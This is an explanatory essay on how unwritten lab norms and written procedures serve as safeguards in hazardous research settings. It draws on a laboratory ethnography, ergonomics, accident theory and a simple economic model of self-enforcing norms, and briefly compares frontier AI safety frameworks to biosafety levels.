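# Tacit Norms and Written Procedures as Safeguards in High-Stakes Research Organizations

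## What tacit norms and written procedures are, and how they come apart

Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, radioactive isotopes or other hazardous technologies rely on safeguards, meaning any equipment, rule or habit that lowers the chance or size of an accident. In the life sciences this effort is called biosafety, which *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) defines as the practices, controls and containment infrastructure that reduce the risk of accidental exposure to pathogens, toxins and related material, or of their release. Ventilated cabinets and locked doors provide some of this protection by themselves. The rest depends on how people behave at the bench, and both the organization's written instructions and colleagues' unwritten expectations influence that behavior.

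A written procedure is a documented instruction, rule or commitment that sets out how to do a piece of work, so that anyone can compare the work with the text. A tacit norm is a shared expectation about how to work that colleagues teach and enforce without a document. The behaviour it produces is called unwritten practice. Tacit norms differ from tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgement that people acquire by doing and watching, and have trouble putting into words.

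One laboratory provides an example of each. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) reports on 17 months that Evans spent observing "Med Laboratory" (a pseudonym), a group of 41 people who did basic research on blood diseases and cancer at an American university.

The laboratory's radioactivity logbook was a written procedure. The law required everyone who used radioactive isotopes to sign the book, record how much they used, how much they threw away and in which waste container, and declare that they had checked themselves and their equipment. Anyone could then compare the entries with the isotopes in store.

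The regulations called for a laboratory coat during most work with chemicals and biological materials, but under a tacit norm, experienced scientists wore one only when handling something they thought especially dangerous. Colleagues treated the coat as a warning and kept their distance from anyone wearing one. A postdoctoral researcher explained that one workmate wore his only for radioactive work, "so then I know". Newcomers learned the norm through teasing. The standing joke was "Laboratory coats are for when you are cold," and a new PhD student who wore hers all the time heard sarcastic remarks from people walking past.

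One example of tacit knowledge is how a technician moved phenol chloroform, a chemical with toxic vapours, in and out of several dozen small tubes. The written procedure required users to keep the liquid tightly closed but gave no method for doing so while opening tube after tube all day. The technician held the pipette in her left hand and uncapped and recapped each tube with two fingers of her right, fast enough that little vapour escaped. She had learned this from the postdoctoral researcher she worked with.

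A manager could write the coat norm down in one sentence. One-handed recapping is harder to describe in writing, and skills like this can be lost even when they are taught in person. Another technician at Med Laboratory learned a careful way of dissecting mouse embryos in separate droplets, forgot it, and worked out a sloppier way that put liquid waste in a bin meant for needles.

The British epistemologist Michael Polanyi distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a biosafety officer (the person who oversees biosafety for an institution) applies this distinction to 28 years in the job. Explicit knowledge is what a person can explain and hand on, while tacit knowledge builds up from individual experience. At the University of New Hampshire, the officer had spent many hours learning how the steam pipes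 of a high-containment laboratory fed its autoclave, the machine that sterilizes waste. When a pipe burst in the ceiling, the officer knew at once to turn off the steam.

People often use the term "safety culture" for the shared assumptions and habits of an organization that affect safety, including its norms, skills and attitudes toward rules. The term is convenient but loose, and Evans and Silbey note that scholars have struggled to define what makes such a culture reliable.

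### Work as imagined and work as done

Observers have long noted that people do not work exactly as their instructions describe, and ergonomists, who study how people carry out their work, were the first to turn this observation into a method. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, traces the method to André Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and Jean-Marie Faverge, a statistician, who selected adults for training courses in France after the Second World War. They found that the aptitude tests then in use did not match the tasks people faced. Their 1955 book *L'analyse du travail* distinguished what workers do, meaning the requirements of the task, from how they do it, meaning the steps a particular person takes to meet those requirements.

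French ergonomists distinguish *le travail prescrit* (prescribed work) from *le travail réalisé* (realized work). The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011) lists reasons why the two differ. Workers use different strategies, and the same worker varies from day to day. Conditions fluctuate, and random events require responses that the plan left out. Sometimes the planner did not know the actual conditions. The prescribed task still remains "the central reference" for workers, even those who end up transforming it, so the gap is no reason to think that instructions have no influence.

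The English terms are work-as-imagined and work-as-done. *The importance of understanding work-as-done* (Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton, 2023) traces the contrast to two 1983 publications, one of them by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. Hollnagel's *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017) defines work-as-imagined as people's explicit or implicit assumptions about how they or others should work, and work-as-done as how someone actually does a job, in one case or routinely.

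Hollnagel distinguishes how people imagine their own work from how they imagine other people's. Someone who plans a morning's tasks and falls behind notices by lunchtime and adjusts. A manager or regulator who writes a procedure is usually somewhere else, working from late or partial information, and may never learn that the procedure doesn't match the work. The second kind causes the trouble for safety rules, and "work-as-imagined" usually refers to how managers, designers or regulators believe a job is done, often as they have described it in procedures.

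Hollnagel also makes the stronger claim that it is "impossible, in practice as well as in principle, precisely to prescribe" work. Any prescription assumes that known conditions stay within narrow limits. Chip factories and drug plants come close to this, at considerable cost, but most workplaces do not. Hollnagel therefore rejects forcing people to match the plan, and also rejects rewriting the plan to match whatever people do, because the work keeps changing. Hollnagel instead recommends learning what shapes the work and keeping its variation "within acceptable limits". The argument rests on the variability of working conditions, for which Hollnagel offers no measurements. It also leaves open who sets the acceptable limits, which is a large part of the problem in a laboratory that handles pathogens.

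Steven Shorrock, a psychologist and ergonomist, adds two categories to work-as-imagined and work-as-done. In a 2016 post that Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019) quotes at length, he describes work-as-prescribed, the work as procedures lay it down, and work-as-disclosed, the work as people describe it to others. The four categories overlap only partly. Shorrock's slides, *Mind the Gap* (2021), name some of the mismatches. A "defunct" procedure still exists, but nobody follows it. "Taboo" work is work that people do but don't talk about, and that procedures usually don't mention.

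The taboo category causes the most difficulty for outsiders assessing an organization. They can learn about work-as-prescribed from a safety manual and work-as-disclosed from interviews, but neither is work-as-done. Researchers who study work and organizations have the same trouble because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, they rely on surveys and interviews far more than on observation.

### Following a rule and being safe

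According to Slater, Nomoto and Steen (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Non-Compliance in Complex Operational Systems*, industries such as aviation, health care and nuclear energy traditionally operate on the assumption that "compliance equals safety; deviation equals risk". If that were right, people who followed a procedure would always be safer than people who didn't. Med Laboratory had cases of all four combinations. ("Safe" here means that the practice kept the risk of an accident down, whether or not anyone came to harm.)

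The laboratory's written procedure for using a lentivirus was both followed and safe. The virus could infect a person through broken skin, with unknown effects. Anyone starting work with it had to hang a sign on the door and announce the work aloud, and people always did. Colleagues nodded to show they had heard, and if they didn't, the user repeated the announcement. Nobody can see or smell a virus, so the sign gave everyone in a crowded room information they could not otherwise have had.

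Following written rules can itself make work unsafe. Regulations required Med Laboratory to use an exhaust hood, a ventilated enclosure that draws fumes away, for chemicals with toxic vapours. The law also required a place to collect hazardous waste. Each requirement was sensible alone, but the laboratory used its only chemical hood for both. Evans and Silbey judge that working in the hood had become impractical and even hazardous because mixed waste chemicals stood there awaiting removal. The laboratory's senior scientist described a similar conflict. The rules required gloves when carrying cells and forbade gloves in the lift, but the cells had to travel by lift.

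Work can be safe even when a written procedure is not followed, and the scientists saw their unworn lab coats this way. They thought a coat worn all day would stop working as a warning, and one technician's mentor believed coats made people clumsy and spills more likely. The evidence is thin, though. Evans and Silbey base their favourable view on observation and interviews, and did not compare injuries or exposures with and without coats. At UCLA, a technician who was not wearing a coat died of burns from a chemical that ignites in air. Emergencies provide a firmer case. *A cognitive approach to safe violations* uses a nuclear accident and a crash-landing to show that breaking procedure does not always make a system less safe.

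Some departures from written procedure are unsafe. A postdoctoral researcher found radioactive liquid in an oven that he shared with colleagues, along with two unlabelled radioactive tubes. The last entry in both the logbook and the oven's sign-up sheet was his own, from months earlier, so he could not tell who had made the spill or how long it had been there. The amounts were low, and the senior scientist thought skin contact could cause a burn at worst, but people were alarmed that one of them was using isotopes carelessly and they didn't know who.

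People can depart from a procedure by mistake or on purpose. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* calls the first kind errors and the second violations. The laboratory treated the spill as a failure of training, whereas the scientists who left their coats on the hook knew the rule. Because violations usually cause no harm, they can lead to normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a warning sign or a departure from a standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. Evans and Silbey, citing the sociologist Diane Vaughan, warn that after enough small deviations workers may struggle to tell a trivial error from a serious one.

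Saying that a rule is "followed" can also be misleading. Fire rules required 18 inches of clear space below the ceiling, but for most of the year Med Laboratory's shelves were piled higher than that. Before each annual inspection, the senior scientist went round with a marked ruler and had everything above the line taken down, and afterwards the piles grew back. An inspector would have recorded that the laboratory kept the rule. This is symbolic compliance, which means following a rule for inspections but not in daily work.

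### What is particular about research organizations

Factories and airlines also have gaps between procedure and practice, but the gaps are wider in research organizations, partly because the hazards are new. A laboratory like Med Laboratory regularly makes chemicals and viruses whose dangers nobody yet knows, so no rule can cover them in advance. The regulations it does have were designed mainly for mass production, as Huising and Silbey (2013) observe in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*.

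Informal arrangements fill some of the gap. When one Med Laboratory scientist began using hydrofluoric acid, which can kill on contact with skin, he brought a first-aid kit to the group meeting and showed it round, which alerted everyone to the new danger. The senior scientist later decided that this was no longer enough, because the group had grown too large for people to know each other's work. "I do not know what people do three benches away," he said.

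Researchers also have unusual freedom from supervision. Huising and Silbey describe a university as an administrative hierarchy alongside a self-governing body of professors, with safety staff on the less prestigious administrative side. They write that what professors regard as academic freedom looks to regulators like mismanagement, if not anarchy. The biosafety officer writing in Issues in Science and Technology learned early that someone with the authority to close a laboratory might not be able to do so in practice, and that tenured professors often got more leniency than other staff.

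Tacit norms are also more vulnerable to turnover than written procedures, because they last only if the people who remain teach them to newcomers. At Med Laboratory, 15 of the 41 members left and were replaced during the 17 months of fieldwork. Technicians usually arrived straight from college, and scientists from other laboratories brought different habits for the same materials. The new PhD student found it hard to tell which of her seniors' omissions were expert judgement and which were laziness.

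Finally, outsiders have trouble judging the work. Environmental inspectors at one American university found that one unit had no accidents, spills or emissions but could not show them what it did to prevent them. The unit may have had excellent unwritten practices or just been lucky. Committees that review research on paper depend on what researchers tell them. The same biosafety officer recalls a scientist who left part of a plague project off the registration form, an omission that came out only under questioning.

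Biosafety levels are the best-known attempt to let outsiders judge a laboratory's containment. They grade laboratories from 1 to 4 by how hazardous their biological agents are and how far people can control the hazard, with stricter requirements for the building and for behaviour at each higher level. Level 2, for instance, suits moderate hazards that are unlikely to spread through the air. Laboratory members still develop some of the procedures themselves. At Med Laboratory, which ran at an intermediate grade known as 2+, members worked out their own virus procedures with the university's safety office.

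The nearest counterpart at companies that build the most capable AI models is the frontier safety framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and limit those risks. Each developer writes its own framework, whereas biosafety levels apply across many laboratories.

Such a framework is work-as-prescribed, and the staff's daily conduct may fall short of it or go well beyond it. The accident-free unit whose staff could not explain how they worked and the shelves cleared for inspection day are opposite cases, but both raise the questions of when a written procedure protects people, when a tacit norm does, and how an outsider can tell.

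## Theories of when rules and norms protect

Disagreements about when written procedures protect people usually stem from different views of what a safety rule is. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules published since 1986 and sorted it into two views. Under model 1, experts write rules as fixed and complete limits on workers' choices, managers impose them, and a violation is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. Under model 2, workers are the experts. They develop rules locally as routines, and their competence lies largely in adapting a rule to situations more varied than its writer imagined.

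The two models differ mainly in who may make and change rules. Only model 1 requires rules to be written, but written rules can also fit model 2. Med Laboratory's written virus procedures, for example, are closer to model 2 because the laboratory's own members helped devise them.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the two models

Hale and Borys listed strengths and weaknesses of both models, and *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the lists with explanations.

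Model 1 mostly helps people who don't know the job well. Inspectors can compare the work with a document, newcomers get a ready-made way of doing the task, and everyone knows in advance what counts as a breach and what will follow from it. Its weaknesses show up with experienced staff. Managers who hold to model 1 treat workers as "dumb robots", assume that anyone who breaks a rule chose to, and consider a rule finished once it is issued. When an exception turns up, they can only add another rule, so the rule book grows.

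Model 2 accounts for exceptions better because it assumes they will occur. It also explains how a general rule becomes a working routine, which then serves as the organization's memory of how to handle a situation. But regulators can't see rules that a group makes and revises for itself, novices have trouble learning them, and the organization may stop managing them. It is also hard to distinguish an expert's sound departure from a rule from one made out of ignorance, and the new PhD student at Med Laboratory had this difficulty with her seniors.

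Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues used the lists to study a 55-person flight squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force. From interviews with 12 members, they collected 33 situations in which goals such as safety, productivity and obeying the rules conflicted. In 22 of them, the squadron had invented its own routine. For example, requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork, so staff condensed the information onto one page. That routine was within the rules, but 12 of the 22 broke them, and seven of those 12 were invisible outside the squadron.

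The researchers judged that four routines made the work safer and four made it slightly riskier. Three of the four riskier ones broke a rule. Of the 22 routines, they found only one that had been tested for new risks. The numbers are small, the researchers scored the risks themselves from what interviewees told them, and they had picked the squadron because it seemed good at improvising. They attributed the secrecy to managers' insistence on compliance, as in model 1, which led people to hide their routines so that nobody could check whether they were dangerous.

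Most workplaces use some of each model. For *The fog of work*, Hartley, Dainty and colleagues conducted interviews and spent 25 days observing each of the organizations they studied in health care, construction and logistics. Managers relied more on rules from above where conditions were controlled, and gave expert workers more freedom where conditions kept changing. Delivery drivers, for instance, combined formal training in lifting with what colleagues had shown them, and decided whether to ask for help partly based on whether a colleague was nearby and how busy that colleague was.

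### Keeping rules up to date

Hale and Borys wanted to keep the strengths of both models. In a companion paper with nearly the same title, Hale and Borys (2013) propose that organizations put most of their effort into monitoring and adapting rules after issuing them, through regular talks between the people who follow the rules and their immediate supervisors. Hale, Borys and Adams (2011), in *Regulatory Overload*, set out the cycle in nine steps:

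1. Monitor how people use the existing rules and give them feedback.
2. Evaluate the rules by looking at errors, violations and exceptions.
3. Enforce the good rules.
4. Work under those rules and deal with exceptions.
5. Redesign or scrap bad and superfluous rules.
6. Study the activity and its risks as people really carry it out, and decide which controls need a rule.
7. Write the rules.
8. Test and approve them, and store them in the organization's memory.
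9. Communicate them, and train people to use and adapt them.

If people aren't following a rule, managers have to find out in the step 2 evaluation whether the fault lies with the rule or with the people, and then either redesign the rule or enforce it. Under model 1, they would go straight to enforcement.

The cycle breaks when a distant regulator sets the rule. The organization can no longer rewrite or drop a rule that doesn't fit, so steps 2 and 5 disappear, and managers look for an interpretation the inspector will accept. Hale and colleagues expect this to produce token compliance. Med Laboratory's practice of clearing its shelves once a year for the fire inspection fits that expectation well.

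Hale and colleagues also distinguish rules by how much they leave open. A goal sets a result, such as a limit on the mercury a factory may release. A process rule specifies how to arrive at safe behaviour, for example by requiring a risk assessment before any new task. An action rule prescribes the behaviour itself, like wearing a hard hat on a building site. Action rules are the easiest to check. But the more of them there are, the more often people meet a case that a rule doesn't fit, and they respond by breaking the rule or adding more rules. Hale and colleagues call this the compliance paradox.

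They don't conclude that action rules are always worse. Emergencies favour settling the action beforehand because they leave little time to decide. Work in which many people have to predict each other's behaviour also favours it, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road. The announcement that Med Laboratory members made before using a lentivirus served the same purpose.

Most of this is argument with little measurement behind it. Hale and colleagues acknowledge that they found limited empirical work on how large rule sets affect companies. They wrote for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University known for its scepticism about regulation. Hale and Borys proposed the cycle for others to test in the field.

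### Two ways to fail in an emergency

The contrast between the models goes back to *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003), where Dekker examined what they mean for a person facing something unexpected. That person can fail by following the procedure when the situation calls for something else, or by departing from it without knowing enough and making matters worse. Other people will blame them for rigidity in the first case and for disobedience in the second.

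Dekker's example of the first failure is the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, after smoke appeared in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early. The captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and delayed the decision about fuel. The fire spread, the crew lost control, and all 229 people on board died. The pilots could not know how bad the fire was, and Canada's Transportation Safety Board later calculated that they could not have landed at Halifax in time whatever they did, so the case is not a clear example. The 1949 Mann Gulch forest fire in Montana is a clearer one, because the firefighters who died there were those who obeyed the standing instruction to carry their tools everywhere.

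Dekker cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that named pilots' deviation from procedure as the primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker questions what such counts can prove, because flights that end safely may include just as many deviations, and a study of accidents alone cannot show whether they do.

Managers often respond to an accident by demanding stricter compliance. Dekker argues that this only makes people wait for more evidence before they depart from a procedure, so fewer adapt rashly but more adapt too late. Giving people more leeway has the opposite effect. To reduce both kinds of failure, an organization has to make people better at judging when a procedure fits their situation.

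The weak part of the proposal is how to teach that judgement, and Dekker concedes that this "remains elusive". An airline researcher noticed that overloaded pilots drop some tasks before others, and suggested teaching them which ones to drop. Tacit norms pose a similar difficulty. Experienced colleagues can pass on a sense of when a procedure stops applying, but only if they have met such situations themselves.

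### Drift

Both failures that Dekker describes happen in a moment. Other theories explain how unsafe practice builds up over years while everyone involved acts in ways that seem sensible to them.

Rasmussen (1997) points out in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that no job description settles every detail, so people fill in the rest by trying small variations. Because managers push toward lower cost and workers prefer less effort, these variations move practice steadily toward the boundary of safe operation. Nobody notices, since a hazardous plant has several layers of defence, and when one person weakens a layer the others still hold. How far anyone can safely go comes to depend on what people in other departments have already done, and eventually a normal variation in somebody's work sets off an accident.

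Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure each reduced the safety margin. Different people made these decisions in different places, and none could see their combined effect. Rasmussen thought that if the last mistake had been caught, another cause would have triggered the accident later.

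Rasmussen accepts that top-down rules can work in a stable setting, where planners can analyse each task beforehand, but they fall behind when technology and markets change quickly. Safety culture campaigns do push back against the pressures of cost and effort, but only for as long as somebody keeps them up. Widening the safety margin may not help either, because people adapt and use up the extra room. Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. That is good advice where someone can find the boundary, which is often impossible in research on a new pathogen.

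In a second account, practical drift, practice departs from written rules even without pressure to cut costs. ISHN's *Catch the invisible drift* recounts that Colonel Scott Snook coined the term after studying a 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Dekker, drawing on Snook and others, describes how drift happens. Planners write rules for the worst case, when every unit's actions must fit together tightly. On most days the work requires less coordination and the rules seem excessive, so each unit finds quicker ways. When nothing goes wrong, the quicker way becomes the norm, and the next small departure starts from there. Within a single unit, this is the normalization of deviance. The danger comes when a rare event makes the units depend on each other again, because each follows its own local practice while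 assuming that the others still follow the written rules.

After the shootdown, headquarters issued new rules in documents several inches thick, meant to guarantee that it would never happen again. Under Snook's theory, such rules make further drift more likely because they fit ordinary days even less well than the old ones did. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker considers drift into failure a large part of the remaining risk in aerospace, and hard to capture with models that look for broken parts.

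Drift is a particular problem for tacit norms because colleagues teach and enforce the shortcut just as they once taught and enforced the careful method. A written procedure at least preserves the original standard, so someone can measure how far practice has moved from it.

### Can culture make hazardous systems safe?

Rasmussen's doubts about safety campaigns touch on an older dispute. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some technologies will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. In these systems, failures in different parts interact in ways nobody foresaw (he called this interactive complexity), and steps follow one another with so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it (tight coupling). Operators need freedom to improvise on the spot to handle the complexity, but they need drill and central control to handle the tight coupling.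 An organization can't fully provide both, so Perrow called the resulting accidents normal.

Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, and the psychologist Karl Weick, studied organizations that use dangerous technology but have remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants. Their high-reliability theory attributes this record to habits such as constant attention to small failures, reluctance to accept simple explanations, and letting the person with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank. Weick also proposed an answer to Perrow's dilemma, in which strong tacit norms in effect replace central control. If training and shared stories give everyone the same assumptions, people can decide on the spot and still act as central managers would have wanted.

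In the 1990s, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which looked like a success for high reliability. Sagan found a long run of close calls, however, and sided with Perrow. Extra safeguards had sometimes created new dangers, and people who feared blame had hidden errors that others needed to learn from.

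The two sides disagree about what an accident-free record shows. La Porte and colleagues took it as a sign that an organization was doing something right, though they did not promise that the record would last. Sagan thought it could just as well be luck, and that close calls were better evidence. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because its defenders can say of any system without an accident that its accident hasn't happened yet. Large accidents are too rare for counting them to settle the dispute.

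Perrow classed universities and research firms as complex but loosely coupled systems, where there is usually time to stop and recover, but he classed recombinant DNA work as tightly coupled. A laboratory may therefore be able to rely on its culture for most of its work but need more than culture for a few operations.

Ding (2024), writing about military software, objects that both theories start too late in a system's life. Contractors often develop the software with little input from the people who will use it, and their decisions can contribute to an accident decades later. Ding's cases include the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If Ding is right, even excellent norms among operators may not make up for a poor design they had no part in.

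### When a norm enforces itself

None of these theories specifies how strong a norm has to be to survive. Economists have a way to approach this question, developed for business agreements that no court enforces. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, use models of repeated dealings to study informal agreements that last because both sides value the future relationship. The economist Halac defines such an agreement as self-enforcing if each party would rather honour it than break it and end the relationship. The value people place on the relationship therefore limits what they can credibly promise.

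The simplest version of this reasoning also applies to a tacit norm. Suppose colleagues who trust a researcher lend equipment, give warnings and help with experiments, and the researcher gets a benefit V from this each year. Breaking the norm brings a one-off gain G, such as an afternoon saved by skipping a decontamination step. If colleagues find out, they withdraw their trust for good.

Future benefits count for less than present ones. Let d be the weight that the researcher gives today to a benefit one year away. It is the product of patience, a number just below 1 for someone who cares about the future, and the chance of still being in the laboratory next year. The trust that the researcher stands to lose is then worth

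dV + d²V + d³V + … = dV/(1 − d)

and the researcher keeps to the norm if

G ≤ dV/(1 − d).

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, G is 10, V is 2 and patience is 0.95. If 95% of staff stay each year, d is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the right-hand side is about 18.5. This exceeds G, so the norm holds. If only 80% stay, with the same hazard and no change in anyone's character, d falls to 0.76 and the right-hand side to about 6.3, so the norm fails. The tipping point is a retention rate of about 88%.

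If departures were evenly spread, turnover at Med Laboratory during the fieldwork implies that roughly 73% of people stayed each year. With the same invented values, the right-hand side of the condition would be about 4.4. The laboratory's norm about coats still survived, plausibly because following it was no inconvenience, so G was close to zero. The condition seriously limits only norms that take time or cause discomfort, as many safety norms do.

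Two extensions help compare norms with written procedures. If colleagues notice only some breaches, the expected loss from a breach shrinks in proportion. With 95% of staff staying, the norm in the example survives only if colleagues notice at least 54% of breaches. A written procedure can add a penalty from outside the group. With 80% staying, an expected penalty worth about 3.7 would make up the shortfall. But formal rules may also weaken a norm. If locks and inspections protect everyone regardless, colleagues' trust is worth less, and V falls. In *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy recall that they began modelling interactions between formal and informal incentives in 1991 and later saw links with organizational culture.

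The condition leaves out a good deal. Many people follow a safety norm out of conscience or fear of injury, which makes G smaller than the time saved would suggest. Halac points out that people often don't know how much the other side values the relationship, and a newcomer to a laboratory can hardly know. Turnover also removes the people who teach the norm, which the formula doesn't include. The same condition can sustain bad norms, such as an expectation that members keep quiet about spills.

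According to *Forgiveness in Vertical Relationships*, third parties can't enforce relational contracts because they can't judge whether the parties kept their promises. Likewise, a safety inspector can't enforce a tacit norm because the inspector can't judge whether staff followed it.

### Predictions

Taken together, the theories give five predictions that evidence from laboratories and other workplaces can test.

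1. Detailed written procedures should protect least where hazards are new, because their authors have not met the cases that matter. Expert judgement should do better there, and so should process rules such as a required risk assessment. Tacit norms have no special advantage with a hazard that is new to everyone, as colleagues have had no time to form them.

2. High turnover should damage tacit norms more than written procedures. The damage should be greatest for norms that are tedious to follow, and small for those, like the coat norm, that people find convenient.

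3. Tacit norms should work better in small groups, whose members see each other's work. As a group grows, breaches go unnoticed more often and more people need to predict what others will do, so written action rules should become more useful. The senior scientist at Med Laboratory came to a similar view as his group grew.

4. Colleagues should be able to police breaches that they can see, such as an unannounced virus experiment. Breaches that leave no trace, or that other layers of defence conceal, should persist under a norm until someone introduces a record, an instrument or an inspection.

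5. Production pressure should erode tacit norms, since it raises the gain from a shortcut. Whether written procedures resist it better is open to dispute. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, cite the argument that written limits act as a barrier against the pressure to do more and riskier work, whereas Rasmussen expects written limits to erode too. Their own three months with an Australian water utility give the barrier argument little support. Repair crews often stopped a job, usually by handing it to a better-placed crew, but procedures seldom led them to stop. The crews reasoned that whoever took over the job would face the same procedure and the same conditions.

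## Fieldwork in bioscience laboratories

The predictions about norms and procedures concern what people do on ordinary days, which is best learned by spending a long time with them. Few researchers have done so in bioscience laboratories. Evans and Silbey give the most detailed account in their study of Med Laboratory, where they set out to explain why the same scientists always obey some safety rules and disregard others.

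Evans began the fieldwork in 2009 and spent about two and a half days a week in the laboratory as a newcomer. She took the university's safety training, then followed individual scientists for one to three days at a time while they explained their experiments and how they protected themselves. She observed for several months before holding 33 interviews with 30 members, so that both sides could refer to things she had seen. When something went wrong, such as a spill, she followed the incident until the group had settled it.

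From these notes Evans and Silbey picked out 230 "safety events", episodes, observed or recounted, in which people handled or discussed hazardous materials. An event could be a training session, a dispute over technique or a routine experiment. They reduced the events to 33 recurring practices. For each practice they checked the university's safety website and the regulations to see whether a legal rule covered it, since scientists might be wrong about the law. Then they worked out who followed the practice and how consistently.

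### Four hazards

Safety law at Med Laboratory dealt mostly with bodily harm to workers and harm to the environment, which includes the building, the sewers and the surrounding community. The scientists recognized both but also worried about two hazards the law left out. One was contamination of their experiments, which could ruin weeks of work. The other was damage to what Evans and Silbey call collegial sociality, the trust that allows people to share skills, equipment and a crowded room. The head of the laboratory had advised the new PhD student to learn as many techniques as she could to trade with colleagues later. Someone who handled dangerous material badly lost standing in that exchange. Members checked on one another constantly, glancing at neighbouring benches and sniffing the air for vapour.

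The hazards that a practice addressed went together with how members treated it:

| How members treated the practice | Number of practices | Where the rule came from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant compliance | 15 | Law (9), the laboratory itself (6) | Signing the radioactivity log, announcing virus work, cleaning shared refrigerators |
| Discretionary compliance | 6 | Law | Wearing coats, wearing gloves with human cells, calling a specialist team to chemical spills |
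| Expert practice | 9 | No specific rule | Keeping phenol vapour down, avoiding contact with surfaces, reducing liquid waste |
| Symbolic compliance | 3 | Law | Clearing shelves and corridors before an inspection |

All 15 constant practices guarded against all four hazards. Members expected everyone to follow them and objected when somebody didn't. They treated the laboratory's own six rules much like the legal ones, even though the laboratory couldn't fine anyone or close a bench.

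Evans and Silbey emphasize how many hazards a practice addressed. Their coding also supports a simpler reading, in which trust among colleagues mostly explains how members treated a practice. They marked trust as at stake in all 15 constant practices and all nine expert ones, but in none of the discretionary or symbolic ones. Wearing gloves to handle human cells protected the body, the environment and the experiment, but members still treated it as a matter of judgement.

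The pattern is tidy partly because of the researchers' method. They derived the four hazards from the same notes they then sorted, and they recorded a hazard when members acknowledged it, so a practice that members took seriously was likely to collect more marks. The row for calling the spill team has no mark for trust, although a chemical spill obviously affects the neighbours. In three of the 33 rows, the stated number of hazards doesn't match the marks. A fairer test would have one person rate the hazards without knowing how members behaved, and would use a different laboratory from the one the categories came from.

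### Rules that the group enforced

The study's main example of members enforcing a rule on each other is the response to the radioactive spill in the shared oven. The postdoctoral researcher who found the spill emailed the whole laboratory, asked the culprit to come forward and threatened to raise the matter at the next day's meeting. He called the missing log entry a worse violation than the disregard for colleagues. Several people started to wear their radiation badges during work that involved no radiation. The person responsible confessed, and the senior scientist lectured them and sent them for retraining.

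The log exists so that the university and the authorities can account for radioactive material. Members also used it to hold one another to account, which Evans and Silbey take as evidence that a legal rule can strengthen a group's own norms. That seems right, but the log had limits. A Geiger counter found the radiation, and the log didn't help trace it because the person who mishandled the isotopes had also skipped the paperwork. "Constant" compliance in this study therefore describes members' expectation of compliance and their protests when they noticed a breach, not a measured rate.

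The lentivirus procedure offers a cleaner comparison because members treated two parts of the same set of rules differently. The person using the virus had to put up a sign and announce the work, and everyone else in the room then had to put on a coat. Members always enforced the sign and the announcement. If the sign was up and nobody seemed to be working, or the cabinet looked occupied and there was no sign, they asked before starting their own work. They treated their own coats as optional. The virus and the room were the same in both cases, but the announcement warned other people, while the coat protected only its wearer.

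The group also added rules that the law did not require. University training and inspections came once or twice a year at most, so the laboratory named experienced members to oversee virus and isotope work. Newcomers had to report to and train with these members before starting. "It's like an in-laboratory rule," one technician said. In the cell culture room, members had developed an unwritten routine that one of them called the "tissue culture dance". Before standing up, a scientist turned slowly in the chair, raised the culture plates and checked that colleagues had noticed and the way was clear.

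### Rules left to judgement

Coats are the best-known case of discretion in the study. The senior scientist watched for newcomers without coats, especially in the tissue culture room, and made them stop work and put one on. But elsewhere, colleagues ridiculed newcomers who wore them. The new PhD student felt that a recent arrival has limited "political capital", and that someone who keeps asking for a coat and glasses becomes known for it. She called herself and two others the laboratory coat gang.

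Evans and Silbey argue that this arrangement suits both groups. Novices can rely on the written rule until they understand the materials, and wanting to shed their novice status gives them a reason to learn. But a newcomer can look experienced simply by not wearing a coat, and teasing encourages that as much as it encourages learning. A group could avoid this problem by marking novices with a coloured armband or a sign on the bench and letting people wear coats without being teased.

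The concern for trust, and the fear of looking incompetent that came with it, made members careful but also gave them a reason to keep accidents from outsiders. The rules called for the university's hazardous-materials team to deal with chemical spills, but members often cleaned up themselves. When safety staff came, work usually stopped for a while, and everybody learned who had caused the spill and had been unable to deal with it. Evans and Silbey do not say how many spills the safety office never heard about.

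In the phenol case, the technician added the pure phenol under the exhaust hood, then moved to her open bench for the second stage because she and the postdoctoral researcher supervising her agreed that the diluted liquid was less toxic. She relied on quick capping to keep the vapour down. Evans and Silbey report no measurement of the vapour at the bench. The technician needed to cap quickly partly because waste crowded the laboratory's only chemical hood. A second hood would have protected her and her neighbours even when her fingers were tired.

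The study's best evidence on how tacit knowledge fails is a technician who forgot what he had learned. A postdoctoral researcher had taught him to dissect mouse embryos in droplets, which let her draw off and replace the saline and throw away very little liquid. His lapse came up only because Evans had watched both of them and asked about the difference. The postdoctoral researcher then taught him again. Colleagues who had quickly noticed an unannounced virus experiment had either missed his lapse or let it pass.

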